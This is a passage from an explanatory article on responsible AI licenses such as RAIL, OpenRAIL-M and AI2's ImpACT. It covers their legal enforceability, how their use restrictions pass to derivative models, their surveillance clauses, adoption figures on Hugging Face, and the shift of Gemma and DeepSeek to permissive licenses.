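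Even a valid agreement might conflict with federal copyright law, which preempts, or overrides, state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. U.S. courts disagree about how far preemption extends to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that an ordinary two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow it. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics from it. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court saw the claim as an attempt to control copying.

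Judge Alsup of a federal court in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had tried to use its terms to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts. Alsup held that X was trying to create a private copyright system over material it did not own. But he also wrote that copyright should not override state privacy laws.

Henderson and Lemley say behavioral-use clauses have a better chance here than clauses against competition. A ban on impersonating people protects their privacy and a ban on malicious code protects public safety, and neither is mainly about copying. The same reasoning would probably help the detector's surveillance clause, although Henderson and Lemley warn that Alsup's approach could also threaten responsible-use terms. The developer would still have to persuade the court to grant a useful remedy. Because the developer gave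 the detector away, it might have lost no money when the firm misused it, and an order to stop would matter more than compensation.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute could bind the firm wherever it got the detector, and a public authority could enforce it. They acknowledge that licenses have one advantage. The First Amendment may prevent the U.S. government from banning some hate speech and disinformation, but a private licensor can ask people not to produce it.

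California has combined the two methods. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers to make licensees keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether the provider owns a copyright.

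### The authors' proposed remedies

Contractor and colleagues expected enforcement to be difficult, but they worried more about its cost than about whether licensors hold any rights to license. They proposed collections of standard clauses, much like the use-case library discussed at the symposium, and a tool that assembles a license from a developer's choices. Standard wording could help in court, since Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific terms to hold up more often than vague ones. But it cannot create a copyright in model weights or bind someone who never accepted the license.

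The most effective of the proposals is to end a customer's access to an API, a connection that lets customers use a model on the provider's servers. OpenAI did this in January 2024, when it banned the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A provider can act without waiting for a court, but it first has to notice the misuse, which may mean reading customers' confidential data. The method also works only while the provider keeps the weights to itself, whereas RAIL had set out to help researchers who publish their work.

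For those researchers, Contractor and colleagues suggest public lists of violations, which the symposium's participants also discussed. Each entry would describe the violation and give its date and the violator's response. Lawyers could then take up the worst cases for free, especially when one company appeared several times or many companies had broken the same clause. The security firm would probably appear on such a list only if an employee reported it.

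Free legal help would remove an obstacle for individual developers, but cost alone doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits. Some of the world's largest companies attach use restrictions to their models and can easily pay for lawyers. Henderson and Lemley suggest that some may also fear the precedent. If a court enforced a company's terms of use, website owners could cite the ruling against that company for collecting their data.

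The clauses may still deter misuse even if they would fail in court. Henderson and Lemley agree that companies may follow terms of doubtful enforceability to avoid a long dispute. But they worry that the terms also discourage honest researchers from testing models for safety, while people with bad intentions ignore the terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that include penalties for the cumulative use of unenforceable terms. If such penalties applied to model licenses, licensors would have a reason to drop clauses they included only as a warning.

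## The open-model licenses that followed

A year and a half after the symposium, an open research collaboration called BigScience was preparing to release BLOOM, a major multilingual language model, and wanted to rule out some uses of it. The RAIL group helped write the license, according to the RAIL Initiative's blog post *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, which lists the symposium among the group's earlier steps.

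The BigScience license, dated May 19, 2022, restricts the use of the model weights and their derivatives but leaves the code under open source terms. RAIL's 2019 licenses had covered code and finished software. Restricting the weights rather than the code made sense for a large language model, since few people could train an equivalent from the code alone.

BigScience based its restrictions on its ethical charter and on BLOOM's model cards, which describe the model and its limitations. The symposium's organizers had derived their sample clauses in much the same way.

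### The naming scheme and its first users

After the release, people kept asking whether BLOOM was open. Meta had meanwhile released models under licenses that also restricted harmful uses but allowed only research. In August 2022, RAIL introduced a naming scheme to separate the two kinds. A license counts as a RAIL if it forbids certain uses and requires later users to keep at least the same restrictions. Letters after the name show what the restrictions cover:

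- **D:** data used to train a model
- **A:** an application or service, including one that people reach over the internet
- **M:** a model, meaning its weights and other parameters
- **S:** source code

A license that restricts a model and its source code is a RAIL-MS. The prefix "Open" means the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the work on their own terms, as long as they keep the restrictions. BLOOM's license is open in this sense, unlike Meta's research-only licenses.

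BigScience then adapted the BLOOM license for use with any model and called the result OpenRAIL-M. Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text descriptions, came out under a similar license dated August 22, four days after OpenRAIL-M. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes the Stable Diffusion license as another adaptation of the BLOOM text.

The Stable Diffusion license, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), lists 11 forbidden uses, compared with 13 in OpenRAIL-M. It omits OpenRAIL-M's bans on impersonating people without their consent and on publishing machine-generated content without saying so. Both bans seem especially relevant to a program that makes realistic pictures. A flattering fake photograph of a politician would breach OpenRAIL-M but probably not the Stable Diffusion license, which forbids false content only if the purpose is to harm others.

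The BigCode project added a restriction instead. Its OpenRAIL license for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, forbids generating malware.

AAAI, which had hosted the symposium, began offering RAIL licenses to researchers with accepted papers in April 2023. AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023) describes them as an optional way to release code and trained models. RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* provides four licenses, one open and one research-only for models, and the same pair for source code. Researchers who publish at conferences had been RAIL's intended audience since 2019.

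### How the restrictions reach later models

Under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M license, a company that fine-tunes BLOOM (trains it further on new data) to answer customers' questions may sell the result under its own license. The company's license must include OpenRAIL-M's use restrictions as an "enforceable provision", and the company must tell its customers about the restrictions and give them a copy of OpenRAIL-M. The same duties apply if the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, because OpenRAIL-M counts hosting as distribution.

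A second company could send the first company's chatbot thousands of questions and train a smaller model on the answers, without using the original weights. This method is called distillation. OpenRAIL-M counts the smaller model as a derivative if it is trained to perform similarly to the original, so the restrictions apply to it too. A detector of machine-written text trained on the same answers would probably fall outside the definition, because it does a different job.

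OpenRAIL-M treats violators more mildly than the 2019 license does. It drops the power to seize copies and publicize the violation, and it grants the copyright license irrevocably, subject to its terms. The licensor keeps a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this has little practical effect once someone has downloaded the weights.

Some developers have taken seriously the duty to pass on restrictions. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* includes a list of prohibited uses solely to be compatible with Stable Diffusion's license. The project warns that the list makes the license nonfree and recommends it only for models derived from Stable Diffusion.

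In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. The license label changed in about 15% of pairs, mostly from restrictive licenses, including both of Stable Diffusion's, to permissive and other open ones. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal action. A changed label does not prove a breach, because OpenRAIL allows developers to release derivatives under a different license if they keep the original use restrictions. The MIT license has no such restrictions, so releasing a model derived from Stable Diffusion under MIT alone would violate the original terms.

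### Growth until January 2024

A 2024 study by McDuff and colleagues tracked the early growth of RAIL licenses on Hugging Face. In January 2024, 174,163 model repositories there had a license. RAIL licenses accounted for 24% of them, or 41,700, up from 1% in September 2022 and 10% in January 2023. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38%.

Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) found a similar rise but lower figures, from 0.5% in September 2022 to 7% in January 2023. It concluded that the licenses' impact had so far been limited, because permissive open source licenses still covered more than 80% of licensed repositories.

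Counting repositories also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. By downloads, RAIL licenses ranked fourth in the 2024 study, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

Many of the repositories held variants of Stable Diffusion. McDuff and colleagues found that text-to-image models were the most common type under these licenses, and they attribute the growth partly to projects derived from a few famous models. *Quick Guide to Popular AI Licenses* lists counts from May 6, 2024, with 18,631 models under the original Stable Diffusion license, 2,379 under OpenRAIL++, a revised version of it, and 27,919 labeled only "OpenRAIL". If nearly all the models under the first two licenses descend from Stable Diffusion, they make up roughly 43% of the three groups combined.

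The true share is probably higher, since some models with the general label must also be Stable Diffusion variants. The licenses written for BLOOM and StarCoder are not among the twelve most common, so each covered fewer than 1,500 models. Much of the growth therefore came from people who used a popular image generator and kept its license, as they were supposed to. They may not have chosen behavioral-use clauses for their own sake.

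McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licenses for well-known projects. They wanted to share their work but worried about how people might use it, and found that existing open source licenses did not fit their needs. One said that writing a license was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it lacked. All four developers had adopted the licenses, so the interviews don't explain why most developers preferred Apache or MIT.

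### What became of the surveillance clause

The study compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and grouped them into 22 types. Nearly all the licenses dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they varied widely on surveillance.

The 2019 license forbade inferring a person's age, religion and other traits, and separately forbade predicting crime. OpenRAIL-M drops the ban on inferring traits, so inferring them is a breach only if another clause applies, such as one against discriminatory or illegal use. It keeps a version of the ban on predicting crime, forbidding the production of information, such as crime predictions, for law enforcement, the justice system, immigration or asylum processes.

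This reverses the outcome for the shop that records its customers' ages with a camera. OpenRAIL-M would allow the recording as long as the shop broke no law and did not discriminate against or harm anyone. It would also allow the researcher to test the age estimator for bias. OpenRAIL-M removes the old clause's most excessive restriction, but it also permits a good deal of commercial surveillance.

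The law-enforcement clause is also too broad. Read literally, it forbids a lawyer from using BLOOM to translate a refugee's statement for an asylum hearing. RAIL advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for permission. That is reasonable for one lawyer using one model, but it would be slow for anyone who works with many models.

The terms for Meta's Llama 2 language model include no clause on policing or crime prediction. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids inferring sensitive personal information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". A shop could therefore use the model to infer such information about its customers wherever the law allowed it, so the clause gives them little protection beyond the law. The policy also forbids military uses and espionage. McDuff and colleagues count this as a ban on military surveillance, although the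 policy does not use the word "surveillance".

The ImpACT licenses of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit, address surveillance more directly. According to the study's table, they forbid military surveillance, including research on it, and real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. The second ban would cover police who matched faces from a live street camera, but not police who searched the previous day's recordings or a shopping center that ran the same live system for its own purposes.

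AI2 grades each work as low, medium or high risk and sets the license conditions accordingly, instead of writing separate licenses for data and models. People may distribute medium- and high-risk works only internally.

None of the three later texts keeps the general ban on inferring personal traits. This may be partly because BigScience was writing for a language model, which can't process camera footage. But Stable Diffusion generates images, and its license repeats the law-enforcement clause almost word for word, including an example about profiling people from text. Its drafters seem to have adapted the clause very little to images.

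### Unclear drafting and the word "open"

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell finds the license vague about enforcement. It requires the restrictions to be "enforceable" but doesn't specify by whom. Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. It is unclear whether Mitchell or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. Mitchell also notes that distributors must "require" users to comply, but the license doesn't state that users must agree, wording that would point more clearly to a contract.

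In *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023), Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked at Hugging Face and for the RAIL Initiative, argues that licensors can enforce a license but have no duty to. Everyone who redistributes a model becomes a licensor and may act against misuse, which spreads control across the community. On this reading, the company in Mitchell's example would not have to sue. But Muñoz Ferrandis doesn't say whether the victim, who has the strongest reason to sue, could do so. Mitchell would prefer a license that gives victims that right and requires developers to report suspected violations.

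Both RAIL and Mitchell expect the restrictions to deter some people without a lawsuit, but Mitchell suspects that OpenRAIL-M is more a way to express concern than to pursue abusers.

Open source advocates object to the word "open" in the name, because a license that forbids some uses does not meet the Open Source Definition. RAIL replies that "open" refers to free access and redistribution. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, Tarkowski, who directs strategy at Open Future, thinks the more important question is whether the open movement should revise its definitions and accept responsible licensing as a form of openness. Tarkowski later coauthored the 2024 adoption study.

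The Open Source Initiative wrote a new definition of open source AI but kept the freedom to use a system for any purpose. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues write in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) that the initiative began this work partly because behavioral-use licenses were spreading. The dispute over the name therefore remains, although RAIL's own scheme at least makes its meaning clear. A developer who sees only the word "open" may still assume that every use is allowed.

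### Open models in 2025 and 2026

By May 2025, behavioral-use licenses covered 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face, compared with 61.5% for open source licenses. McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption. The number of models with behavioral-use licenses did grow, to about 79,000 of nearly 650,000, but the licenses' share fell by more than half. It had been 24% in January 2024, excluding the licenses of Llama and similar models, which the 2025 figure includes. Adding Llama 2 would have made it 26%.

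The same study reports on a license generator that the RAIL group launched in March 2024. Each license contains 10 mandatory clauses, and developers can choose from 15 optional ones. The tool resembles the library of ready-made clauses that participants discussed at the symposium. Users created 308 licenses in 14 months, far fewer than the tens of thousands of models that inherited a license from Stable Diffusion.

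RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026. Nearly 70% had no license. Among the rest, more than two-thirds had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, and the OpenRAIL family came third after Apache and MIT.

Popular models show a similar pattern. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Permissive licenses covered 61.4% of them. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with use restrictions, including RAIL licenses and those of Llama and DeepSeek. Google's Gemma models, which had their own use policy, made up 3.4%.

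Muñoz Ferrandis predicted in an interview with Analytics India Magazine that large companies would adopt such licenses in the long run. Several did, but two of the best-known model families have since moved away from them.

| Model family | Earlier terms | More recent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Own license with a use policy | Use policy kept for Llama 4 |
| Gemma (Google) | Own terms with a use policy | Apache 2.0 since Gemma 4, April 2026 |
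| DeepSeek | Own license with use restrictions, including for V3 | MIT for R1 (2025) and V4 (April 2026) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Mostly Apache 2.0, with a usage policy that the license does not mention |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | None | Apache 2.0 (2025) |

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives clarity as one reason for the change and says developers can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used the standard MIT license for what was probably the largest open-weight model at the time.

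Only some of the licenses with use restrictions come from RAIL. BigScience's licenses have a documented link to the group, and Stable Diffusion's and BigCode's belong to the same OpenRAIL family. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* probably borrows from them too. It requires distributors to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any type of license or legal agreement", nearly the phrase that puzzled Mitchell in OpenRAIL-M.

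DeepSeek's older license puts its restrictions in an attachment, as OpenRAIL-M does, and Google's earlier Gemma terms appear to borrow OpenRAIL-M's definition of a derivative. Llama's policy covers many of the same harms, such as harassment and deception, but in Meta's own wording, and companies had put acceptable-use policies in their terms of service long before RAIL. If this grouping is right, the two large model families with terms closest to RAIL's have dropped those terms, while Llama's policy, which only resembles RAIL's, has kept its restrictions.

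AI2 also loosened its terms for Dolma, a dataset for training language models, switching from the original ImpACT license to an open data license. McDuff and colleagues report that the switch allowed AI2 to release OLMo, a model trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

Some developers now combine an open source license with a separate use policy. The Swiss model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is released under Apache 2.0, but people must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading it. This gives the developers a record that each downloader agreed. OpenRAIL-M does not require such a record. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights conflicts with such policies and often overrides them. Apache also lets downloaders pass the model on to others, who may never see the policy.
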